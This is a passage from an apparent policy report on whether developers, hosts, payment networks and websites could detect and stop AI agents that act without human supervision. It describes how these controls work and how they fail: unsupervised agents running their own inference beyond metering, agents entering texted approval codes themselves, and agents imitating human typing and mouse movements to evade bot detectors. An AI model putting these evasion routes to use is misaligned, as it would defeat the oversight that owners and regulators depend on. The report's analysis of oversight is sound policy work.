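- Six *monitoring* mechanisms produce evidence of what a system is doing. They include counting the tokens in each request and tracing requests to an account.
- Seven *verification* mechanisms help establish whether such evidence is trustworthy. One is a cryptographic signature that shows a tool call came from a particular model provider and that nobody has altered it.
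- Seven *enforcement* mechanisms limit what the system can do. Among them are rate limits, filters on the model's output, and suspension.

Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of the twenty. Two more need two or three years of engineering, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one, which would use the energy consumed by each request as evidence, is speculative. The ratings are based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and on a less thorough survey of Amazon's.

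"Commercial technology" means only that at least one major provider uses the underlying tool, often for billing or to prevent abuse. Ansari does not claim that a regulator could rely on the tool against someone trying to defeat it.

Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person then rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. They agreed on five, and the second rater was one step stricter on the other two. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74. It falls to 0.53 if small disagreements count as much as large ones, and with so few mechanisms, changing a single rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13. The check gives some support to the count of fifteen, but it did not cover the ratings of how well each mechanism withstands an adversary, which matter more for a ban.

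For those, Ansari considers four kinds of adversary at three levels of resources. "Deployer" has a different meaning here and refers to whoever operates the service that runs the model. The repair firm is a "user" when it buys tokens and a "deployer" if it runs a model itself. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rates adequate.

| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer in Ansari's sense |
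|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (state level) | 3 | 0 |

Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty mechanisms as inadequate against a state-level deployer. They fail because such a deployer runs its own inference, away from the platforms that do the metering and filtering. The other three give partial protection: running the model in a sealed part of the chip that can prove what it ran, signing tool calls, and rate limits. A company with its own chips can avoid Amazon's metering in the same way. Ansari treats models on private hardware as a gap in the coverage of all these tools and doesn't rate them separately.

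The ratings in the first column are more encouraging, but they concern misuse in general, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards. None of the twenty mechanisms measures whether a person is present. The closest is a set of permission gates for an agent, which can include a request for approval before each action.

A cloud platform can impose such gates on agents it hosts. Ansari judges that platforms could use ten of the twenty mechanisms as primary tools, more than governments acting alone, groups of governments or industry bodies could. Platforms also add their own rules to a developer's. For example, Anthropic has its own filters, but Google also screens images sent to Anthropic's models on its platform for suspected child abuse material. Google could add an approval step in the same way, but only for agents whose scaffold runs on its computers.

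### What happened after McColo

Internet companies have cut off harmful hosts before. McColo, a small hosting company in California, rented servers to criminals who used them to control botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent much of the world's spam. On 11 November 2008, two companies that connected McColo to the internet disconnected it after the journalist Brian Krebs showed them evidence. Estimates of the immediate drop in worldwide spam ranged from about half to three-quarters.

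The drop in spam lasted a little over four months. McColo briefly regained a connection through a Swedish carrier, and the operators of one botnet used the time to move its controls to Russia. Another botnet, Srizbi, came back later in November, controlled by servers in Estonia. By the second half of March 2009, Google's email security service was measuring as much spam as before the disconnection.

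Studies of later takedowns found a similar pattern. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined police action against "booters", websites that sell attacks meant to knock other sites offline. Attacks fell significantly but briefly after takedowns of single booters. In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters in an operation that also involved arrests, and attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp and colleagues, 2019) examined the same operation using data from internet carriers and also found only a temporary reduction. One booter soon returned at a new address. In these cases police seized websites rather than disconnecting a host, but customers faced the same choice of giving up or finding another supplier.

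If a single host cut off unattended agents, they would probably recover faster than spam did. The botnet operators had to move their servers and regain control of the hijacked computers, while OpenClaw's owners can change models with one command. Action against all the large hosts at once would have a longer-lasting effect, as the FBI's broader operation did, because a new host would need racks of expensive chips to replace them. Even then, hosts abroad might take the business.

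Finding the targets would be harder too. McColo stood out because so many of its customers were criminals, and the commands their servers sent to hijacked computers were themselves evidence of crime. The large cloud companies also serve hospitals, schools and shops, so nobody could disconnect a whole company. Someone would have to pick out individual customers, and hosts are no better than developers at telling an unattended agent's requests from a supervised one's.

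### Reading customers' work

A host could learn more by reading what its customers' agents send and receive. For the repair firm, that would mean reading its inbox, including customers' addresses, suppliers' bank details and perhaps an employee's message about sick leave. Ansari argues that such monitoring resembles surveillance of communications more than financial reporting. It is unsettled whether privacy law in Europe, the United States and elsewhere would allow enough of it for effective enforcement. Heim and colleagues also reject giving hosts direct access to customers' code and data as a way to verify what those customers run.

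They would instead limit monitoring to the largest customers and to technical measurements such as power use. This is a good answer for training, because the customers are few and mostly companies, which data protection law protects less than it protects individuals. It does not help with a ban on unattended agents, because their owners include families and six-person firms.

Another proposed answer is confidential computing, in which a sealed area of a chip runs a program and issues a cryptographic proof of what it ran. The customer can share that proof and keep everything else hidden, even from the host. In principle, the repair firm could run its scaffold this way and prove that the software includes an approval step without revealing its invoices. The technology exists, but Ansari found that none of the four providers offered it through the interfaces that customers use to reach models.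 The proof would also cover only what happened inside the chip, so it would still be valid if a program elsewhere pressed the approval button instead of a person.

Under a more limited arrangement, hosts would not inspect what their customers store or run. They would keep the names, payment details and connection times that they mostly collect already, and disclose them only in response to a warrant or similar legal demand. Investigators who had traced a harmful agent to a rented server could then find out who was paying for the server. These records would not reveal the repair firm's correspondence or whether anyone was at the bookkeeper's desk.

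## Can banks and payment networks cut off unattended agents?

A payment company can block a payment before it goes through, and it keeps records that the deployer can't alter. Banks and card networks have driven some illegal trades off the internet by blocking payments, notably the sale of counterfeit software. But those sellers needed to collect money from strangers, whereas an unattended agent is more often the buyer, and many agents never handle money.

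### The owner's card and the owner's bank

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with its owner's card. Suppose the repair firm's agent orders a £180 heating element from an online shop. The shop sends the card number and the amount to its own bank, which passes them over Visa's or Mastercard's network to the bank that issued the card. That bank approves or refuses the payment. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) lists what it can consider, including the type of shop, its country, the size of the payment and the money available. None of these shows whether a person or an agent entered the card number.

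*Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an introduction to Google's scheme for agent purchases, notes that today's payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy". When an agent orders the part, the record of consent is therefore the same as if the bookkeeper had ordered it herself. Agents' shopping patterns sometimes reveal them, and Visa's *From bot to buyer* acknowledges that their purchases often trigger older fraud filters. Visa wants to fix this so that legitimate agents' purchases go through.

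A bank has more control over transfers from the firm's account. Under British and European rules, it must normally ask for two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint on a registered phone, before it sends an online payment. If the agent tries to pay a new supplier at 3 a.m., the request goes to the bookkeeper's phone, and no setting in the scaffold can turn that check off. But banks may skip the check for payees the customer has marked as trusted, so the £840 for a regular supplier could still leave the account while she sleeps. And if the bank sends a code by text message, an agent that can read her messages can enter the code itself.

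### Instructions signed in advance

Google and the card networks have designed schemes that identify agents openly. Google's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on "mandates", digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy. In "Human Present" mode, the owner sees the exact basket and price before signing. In "Human Not Present" mode, the owner signs limits beforehand and the agent chooses the purchase.

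Suppose the bookkeeper wants a heating element by Friday, for no more than £200, from either of two shops:

1. Before going home, she approves these limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model. The signed limits name the agent's own digital key, so no other agent can use them.
2. At 2 a.m. the agent finds a suitable part for £180. The shop signs a record of the basket, and the agent signs a mandate for that basket and another for the payment.
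3. The shop checks the basket against her limits. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment, as does the card network if it is involved. Each must reject a purchase that fails.
4. The agent receives signed receipts. Together with the mandates, they can later serve as evidence of what she authorised.

This gives companies outside the repair firm a record of whether a person approved a particular act, which developers and hosts lack. If a law prohibited unattended purchases, the networks could refuse all purchases made in the second mode. But the specification also lets shops and payment companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a signature made with the owner's credential, and they then depend on the provider's honesty.

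Mastercard developed a compatible scheme with Google and published it in March 2026. Under the draft in Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), an owner's limits last between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's signature on a purchase lasts about five minutes. Software enforces the owner's limits on amount, payee and merchant, but treats the product's name, brand, colour and size as background information. An agent could therefore pass every check after paying £195 for an element for the wrong oven. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, leaves merchants to assess whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation.

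Visa's scheme shows that an agent is involved, but not whether anyone supervises it. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent digitally signs its requests, and the shop verifies the signature with the agent's public key. Visa vets the agents before issuing their keys, VentureBeat reported.

All these schemes are optional. An owner who signs nothing can still have an agent type a card number into an ordinary checkout page, and a ban on the unattended mode would give owners a reason to do so. Enforcing a ban would also conflict with the networks' own business plans. In October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months, according to *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS. In November Visa released a new version of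 Visa CLI, a wallet made for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

### Stablecoins and what their issuers can freeze

An agent can also pay without a card or bank account by using a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. The agent keeps its coins in a software wallet, a program that holds a secret key and signs transfers with it. Anyone can create a wallet in seconds without giving a name.

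The American company Coinbase introduced a protocol called x402 that builds such payments into ordinary web traffic. A server answers the agent's request with a price, the wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached. The seller and any intermediary that processes its payments can each refuse. Both can see the wallet's address and the amount, but the signature proves only that someone or something used the key. Google's protocol works with any means of payment, so an owner could add a mandate, but x402 does not require one.

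The companies behind the two largest stablecoins, Tether and Circle, can freeze coins after issuing them. They add an address to a blacklist in the token's program, and the coins at that address can no longer move. In August 2022, after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from, Circle froze about 75,000 of its dollar coins at addresses linked to the service. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order.

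A stablecoin issuer can freeze an address, but not a person or an agent. The issuer often doesn't know who owns the address, and the owner can move the coins to a new one before the issuer acts. The owner can also swap the stablecoins for bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. Freezing can help a theft victim if investigators have traced the stolen coins. It is of little use against unattended agents in general, because the issuer would first have to know which addresses belonged to them.

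Owners are easier to identify when they buy cryptocurrency with pounds or dollars. Exchanges in most large economies must check their customers' identities, and they can close accounts. But an exchange can see only that the repair firm bought $50 of stablecoins, not whether anybody watched the agent spend them.

| Means of payment | Who can see that an agent is paying | Who can refuse | Record of the owner's consent |
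|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's card, entered at an ordinary checkout | Nobody for certain, though fraud filters may suspect it | The shop, its bank, the card network and the issuing bank | The same as for a purchase by the owner |
| Transfer from the owner's bank account | Nobody for certain | The bank | The owner's login, plus a second proof of identity for some payments |
| Google's and Mastercard's signed mandates | The shop and the payment companies | The shop and the payment companies | The exact purchase, or limits set in advance |
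| Visa's agent signatures | The shop | The shop and the payment companies | Mainly proof of which agent is buying |
| Stablecoins from a software wallet | Nobody for certain, unless the agent identifies itself | The seller and any intermediary, while the issuer can freeze an address | Only that the wallet's key signed |

### Three banks behind most spam

The best evidence that payments can be a chokepoint comes from research on junk email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced everything a spam seller needs, from web addresses to delivery. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, focusing on medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. They identified 45 businesses, known as affiliate programmes, that ran the online shops and paid spammers a commission on sales.

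The researchers then attempted 120 purchases. Their card issuer authorised 76, and 56 were completed. From each authorised order, they could identify the bank collecting money for the seller. Three banks served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam advertising these goods. The researchers could not buy from every site, so they calculated this figure by assuming that all sites in a programme used the same bank. They found only two exceptions when they made repeat purchases.

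Blocking a service that many spammers share works only if they can't easily replace it. One registrar handled almost 40% of the spammers' web addresses, but a spammer could replace an address for less than a dollar. A new merchant account, which lets a business accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange. Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months and found that many programmes had changed banks, but only one new bank had appeared. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks that served spammers. A few undercover purchases could keep the list of those banks current faster than sellers could open new accounts.

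### What sellers did when they lost card processing

McCoy and colleagues tested this idea after brand owners began complaining to the card networks. Over roughly two years they made 429 successful purchases from 40 programmes, which used 30 banks between them. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, so they could compare accounts that had received a complaint with accounts that stopped appearing for other reasons. The table shows what happened on the next purchases from the same programme.

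| Next result | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase succeeded through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Purchase succeeded through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints were much better at forcing sellers to change banks than at shutting them down. Changing banks was expensive, though. Banks commonly withheld 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million.

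The effect was greater on counterfeit software, where one large manufacturer pursued every programme and each new account it opened. Of the 16 accounts that received complaints, 6 had no later successful purchases, compared with 8 of the 44 that received none. These numbers are small, but people on underground forums also described a collapse, and one wrote that all the software programmes had closed. At least two programmes survived by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell other counterfeits.

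Online pharmacies adapted better. In 2010 they labelled close to 90% of their card transactions correctly as medicine sales, but by the last two months of the study they were disguising almost 70% as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics. Some also demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, but this drove away real customers too. Several sellers tried PayPal or Bitcoin, without success. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) later found that undermining payments also limited booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks.

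### The gambling law of 2006

Congress had already taken a similar approach in the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of October 2006, which forbids gambling businesses from knowingly accepting most kinds of payment for unlawful online bets. It does not punish players. The act also required regulators to make banks and card networks adopt procedures for blocking such payments, but full compliance with those rules became mandatory only in June 2010.

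Many operators left long before then. PartyGaming, a London-listed company that ran the largest poker site, earned about three-quarters of its revenue from Americans. Its shares fell 58% on the first trading day after Congress passed the bill, and the company closed its games to American players when the president signed the bill. Other listed companies left too.

But privately owned rivals stayed, and PokerStars replaced PartyGaming as the largest poker site. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars and two other companies. The prosecutors alleged that the companies had disguised players' deposits as payments to hundreds of non-existent online shops selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls. The three companies then stopped offering real-money games to Americans, which suggests that payment blocking needed criminal charges to be effective.

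In 2022 the American Gaming Association estimated that Americans were still betting $63.8 billion a year with illegal bookmakers and offshore websites. The association represents licensed casinos, so it has reason to emphasise illegal competition, and its figure includes bookmakers who don't operate online. Payment controls had removed some of the trade's largest companies, but even a much lower figure would mean that they hadn't ended it after 16 years.

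### An agent on the buyer's side

Spam sellers and poker sites needed merchant accounts to collect money from large numbers of strangers, and few banks were willing to provide those accounts. An agent that buys a heating element is a customer, not a merchant, and Visa alone has 5.2 billion cards and other payment credentials in use. No small group of banks specializes in serving unattended agents, and the repair firm's bank serves the firm for many reasons unrelated to the agent.

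Test purchases would not identify unattended agents either. In the spam cases, an investigator who bought counterfeit software learned who was selling it and which bank collected the money. An investigator who sold the repair firm a heating element would learn which card the firm used, but not whether the bookkeeper had approved the order. The counterfeit software was also evidence of a crime in itself, while the heating element is a lawful product whether a person or an agent ordered it.

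Agents that write code, answer email or break into computers may never make a payment. Their owners often pay for inference, but a bank sees only a payment to OpenAI or Anthropic, much like a chatbot user's. Owners who run an open-weight model at home don't make even that payment. OpenClaw is free, so payment companies could not stop its spread by blocking sales.

The precedents are a much better fit for businesses that *sell* unattended agents. If a law banned selling bookkeeping software that pays suppliers without approval, an investigator could buy a copy, test it and identify the seller's bank. Card networks could then close the account, as they did with sellers of counterfeit software. A similar approach could work against an agent that runs a fraudulent shop, because the shop needs a merchant account whether a person or a program answers its customers.

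### When payment companies become censors

In late 2010, the publisher WikiLeaks began releasing secret American diplomatic cables. Within days, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to it. WikiLeaks said the blockade destroyed 95% of its revenue. Critics of using payment companies as enforcers cite the case because a few private firms nearly cut off a publisher's funding without a trial or public hearing. If the same firms decided which agents could spend money, a mistaken refusal could stop a family or small business from paying its bills.

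Defenders reply that the fault lay in the lack of legal process, which a statute could supply by defining the prohibited payment, requiring the company to give reasons and letting the customer appeal to a court. Courts have intervened in such disputes before. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court upheld an order that Valitor, Visa's local partner, reopen the account that collected donations for WikiLeaks. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), an American appeals court ordered a sheriff to stop pressing Visa and Mastercard to drop a website that carried adult advertisements. But both rulings came after the companies had cut off the money, and the Icelandic one took more than two years.

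A law can also encourage banks to block lawful payments. The gambling law protects a bank from liability if it blocks a lawful payment that it reasonably believed to be unlawful. After New Jersey legalised online gambling in 2013, many banks continued to refuse card payments to the state's licensed sites. A bank ordered to stop unattended agents would face a harder task, because it can look up a casino's licence but can't check whether anyone was at the repair firm's desk when a payment was made at 3 a.m. Its safest course would be to refuse every payment that looked automated, and the bookkeeper would have to prove that she had been there.

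## Can identity checks and websites keep unattended agents out?

To stop unattended agents, a developer, host or bank first has to pick them out from millions of ordinary customers. If websites used identity checks to refuse every agent that did not show who was behind it, nobody would have to search for the forbidden ones. An owner could still run any model on any computer, but the agent could do little online without a credential, a digitally signed statement that a website can check. However, people browse without credentials too, so a website still has to distinguish human visitors from agents that have none.

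### Two orders at 2 a.m.

Suppose a parts supplier lets agents use its website only if they identify themselves. At 2 a.m. the repair firm's agent tries to order a £180 heating element. It signs the request using Web Bot Auth, a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the September version, which adds three lines to each request. In simplified form, the request looks like this:

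```
POST /orders
Host: parts.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.repairfirm.example"
Signature-Input: covers host and signature-agent;
                 created 02:00; expires 02:05; key 7
Signature: k3Vx9...
```

The supplier's website then takes four steps:

1. It visits the address in the `Signature-Agent` line and downloads the public keys listed there.
2. It checks the signature with key 7. Only someone who holds the matching private key could have produced it.
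3. It reads a second signed document, a delegation credential. This names the repair firm as the owner and allows the agent to spend up to £200 on parts before Friday, but not to change the delivery address.
4. It compares the order with those limits, accepts it and records whose agent placed it.

Another agent requests the same part without a signature. The website returns error 403, "Forbidden", and requests a signature. The agent has no credential to send, so it cannot order. The supplier doesn't learn who was running the agent, and doesn't need to know that to block it.

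Web Bot Auth covers only the signature, not the third step. Meunier and Major explain that a valid signature shows who holds a key, but not who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or what it may do. Anyone can publish a key at a new web address and abandon the address after causing trouble. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a "card" that gives an agent's identity, purpose and expected number of requests. But the operator writes the card, so a website that wants more than the operator's word needs someone else to vouch for it.

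In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, much like an aircraft's registration. Others could use it to look up the system's safety certificates or find out whom to contact after an incident. Chan and colleagues thought these identifiers would be most worthwhile for systems that make payments or contact people.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends the protocols behind "Sign in with Google" buttons so that an agent would carry three linked tokens: one for the person, one for the agent and one stating what the person allows the agent to do. A company that already knows the person would confirm their identity, so the tokens would be only as reliable as that company's checks. Google's and Mastercard's payment mandates apply a similar idea to purchases.

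### How many agents identify themselves

Large internet companies have started to adopt signatures. Search Engine Journal reports that Akamai, Cloudflare and Amazon support Web Bot Auth and that Google is experimenting with it. But few agents were using it at the end of 2025, when Staufer and colleagues completed their survey of 30 prominent agents:

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Publishes a stable name and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
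| Signs its requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection | 6 |
| Has no documented default of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |

Browser Use's maker advertised that the agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". The survey relied on public documents, not tests, and more agents may sign their requests now. It also left out home-made agents, and the hobbyists who build them have less reason to sign requests than companies with reputations to protect.

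Websites cannot simply require every request to be signed. Most requests are unsigned, so a shop that refused them would turn away nearly all its customers. Meunier and Major also point out that a missing signature does not show whether the sender is a person or a program.

One company can still change the default for much of the web. Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). These programs collect web pages in bulk for AI companies. Publishers had a commercial reason to want them blocked, because Anthropic's crawler took 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while Google's search crawler took about 14. Crawlers are relatively easy to block because many announce themselves or request huge numbers of pages, but an agent that buys one heating element may do neither.

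### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants the American government to keep a register of agents. He published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), applies to online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, including shops, social networks and financial services. It would create rights and duties for three parties:

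- **Users** could appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings for them on a large platform.
- **Agent providers** would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before their agents used a platform's agent interface. The FTC could let them register by declaring that they met its terms. It or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.
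- **Platforms** could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud or if its user had withdrawn consent. They would have to admit other agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms, although they could set security standards and charge reasonable fees for heavy use. A provider whose agent failed those standards could appeal to the FTC.

An agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and follow its user's directions. It could not hand its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission.

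The draft counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so the repair firm would have to register if it wanted its OpenClaw agent to use Amazon's agent interface. The parts supplier is far too small for the law to cover, so it could admit or refuse agents as it liked.

The bill is mainly meant to promote competition. Start-ups would be able to compete "on equal terms with the biggest tech companies", according to *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the bill by the Office of Senator Mark Warner. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) compares the bill to the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, in which American regulators made the telephone monopoly let customers attach their own equipment.

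The draft does not require anyone to supervise a registered agent. An agent that shopped all night with nobody watching could be lawful, and a large platform might have to let it in even if it would rather not. In this respect the bill is closer to the opposite of a ban. It lets the FTC set special terms for particular commercial settings, including how much access agents may have. The FTC might be able to use that power to require human approval for some transactions, but the draft does not require it to.

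The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Warner introduced it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced version keeps the register, the right to appoint an agent and the platforms' duty to admit registered agents. Like the Hawley–Murphy bill, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The Gottheimer–Lawler bill

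Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It deals with agents inside an organisation's own network, which an employee or software supplier may have started without telling anybody. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for listing every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it and cutting off its access (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

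The institute would have a year to write the standards, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. Most organisations could ignore them, but federal agencies would have to apply them and contractors would face pressure to do the same. A hospital that followed the standards might discover that a supplier had left an agent running in its billing system. The bill, which faces the same January deadline, would not register agents or require any website to refuse them.

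### Which agent placed the order?

Suppose the repair firm's agent makes two copies of itself to compare suppliers, and each copy orders a heating element. The copies then write what they learned into one shared memory file, and a single agent continues from that file. By morning the firm has bought two elements, and the copy that placed the second order no longer exists separately.

Agents are hard to identify because they have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. What looks like one agent may be several instances running on different models. The law article *How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law will need. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity separates one agent from another by sorting them into lasting units with stable goals.

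Thin identity is enough to settle who pays for the second element. Both copies signed with the firm's key, so the supplier knows whom to bill and doesn't need to know which copy placed the order. Thick identity matters when someone wants to exclude the agent but not its owner. It is then hard to say what to exclude, because the faulty copy is gone, its mistaken notes may survive in the memory file, and thousands of other agents that have done nothing wrong may run on the same model.

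Warner's draft avoids much of this difficulty by registering providers instead of individual agents. A provider can lose its registration over a pattern of violations by any of its agents. But the draft also lets a platform block a particular agent for repeated fraud, without defining when a copy with a new key counts as the same agent.

*How to Count AIs* proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, so a victim would have an identifiable defendant with assets. The article also predicts that the AIs in charge of an A-corp would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, which would make each company a stable unit. That assumes agents have lasting goals and protect them. OpenClaw's agents, which start each session by reading their notes, fit that assumption poorly. An A-corp might make it easier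 to hold someone responsible for an unattended agent, but it would also give full autonomy a recognised legal form.

### An agent in its owner's browser

An agent can use the same website as a person, without a special interface. The repair firm's agent can control the bookkeeper's browser on her computer while she is logged in to the supplier's website. The supplier sees the usual browser and internet address, and the right password. The Ninth Circuit regarded this kind of access by Perplexity's shopping agent as access by the user. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill does not address agents that work this way. An owner who didn't want to register could therefore send the agent through the ordinary website.

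Websites can look for differences between how agents and people behave. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where visitors booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. They ran seven browsing agents about 1,000 times each and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. The agents' browsers were often hard to tell apart, but their behaviour was distinctive. Some pasted text instead of typing it, jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page, or scrolled in sudden leaps. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on such features, and it detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial system detected only one.

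This is good evidence that websites could detect today's agents much better than they do, but weaker evidence that they could keep doing so. The study tested only a few agents, which mostly had no need to imitate a person's movements. A developer could add typing delays and curved mouse paths to an agent's scaffold, and Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like humans.

If a detector wrongly flagged one human visitor in 200, a platform with 50 million customers would also challenge 250,000 real people. Some would be blind or disabled users who navigate by keyboard or dictate their text, so they do not move a mouse as the students did.

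### What strict exclusion would cost people

As agents become harder to recognise, a website that excludes unidentified ones has to require more proof of identity from every visitor. It could require people to log in with a verified identity before they read a forum or compare prices. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone looking for advice about a violent partner, would have to identify themselves or stay away.

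From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted on them. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular sites, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no clear reduction in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. The rule targeted abusive comments rather than software, but a similar rule against agents would create the same stores of personal data.

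One answer to the privacy objection is a credential that proves someone is human without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scheme. An issuer, perhaps a government, would check once that the applicant was a real person and had no other credential from that issuer. Cryptography would then let her prove this to websites without letting them or the issuer link her visits.

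The scheme could protect anonymity much better than real-name logins. It could also make it harder for one person to open thousands of accounts, which would limit how many that person's agents could operate. But it would do little to stop one unattended agent from using one account, because the bookkeeper could let her agent use her credential, just as she lets it use her password.

Credentials for agents raise privacy problems too. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to a person, because websites could use them to track that person. They recommend keys that represent a company or role. That suits the repair firm, but a family's agent has no company to represent, except perhaps the one that sold it. The seller could sign the agent's requests and keep the family's name private unless a court ordered disclosure. This would be a reasonable compromise for commercial products, but a self-built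 agent has no seller to hold the owner's name.

Identity checks could also harm competition. Whoever decides which credentials are acceptable also decides whose agents can work. A large shop could admit its own assistant and reject its rivals' on security grounds, and volunteers who write free scaffolds might be unable to afford certification. Warner's draft partly addresses this by requiring that registered agents be admitted, and self-declaration would keep registration cheap. Web Bot Auth does not require operators to make arrangements with each website in advance.

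These protections depend on enforcement. Goodman points out that the European Union has struggled to enforce similar access rules against Apple and Meta. She also warns that the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss commissioners of independent agencies. An administration that disliked a company could press the FTC to remove that company's agents from the register, which would let every large platform refuse them.

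### An identified owner can still be asleep

When the repair firm's agent placed its 2 a.m. order, the supplier knew who owned the agent, what it was allowed to buy and where to send a complaint. The supplier could not tell that the bookkeeper was asleep. Even if the credential included a field marked "supervised", the supplier would have only the firm's word for it. A fingerprint check on the bookkeeper's phone, like the one banks use, would be better evidence of supervision, but only at the moment of the order.

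Credentials would be more useful for punishing deployers after an agent causes harm. The anonymous hobbyist in the earlier calculation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught. If his agent could not open an account or buy anything without a credential traceable to him, a victim's complaint could lead investigators to him, and his chance of being caught after causing harm would be far higher. He would still face little risk of being caught if his agent worked unsupervised on his own files, or browsed as if it were him and gave nobody a reason to complain.

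## What do the controls on algorithmic trading show?

The parts supplier could identify the repair firm but couldn't tell whether anyone there was awake. Financial exchanges have been in that position for decades, because they let programs place orders that no person has approved. A simple trading program is cheap to write, and it acts far faster than anyone can review. By 2009 such programs were placing at least half of all orders on American futures markets, according to estimates cited in the CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013). (The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates those markets.)

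After several expensive accidents, regulators required automatic limits, mainly at the point where trading programs connect to the market, and made licensed firms responsible for those limits. They still did not require a person to approve each order.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton in *Crash Cart* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The investor was widely reported to be the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

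The program set its orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). This created a feedback loop in which the first sales increased trading volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster (*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010)). High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, had accumulated about 3,300 contracts. They sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, which added to the selling pressure.

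Other trading programs spread the fall from futures to shares, and the main indices lost more than 5% in minutes before recovering almost as quickly. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

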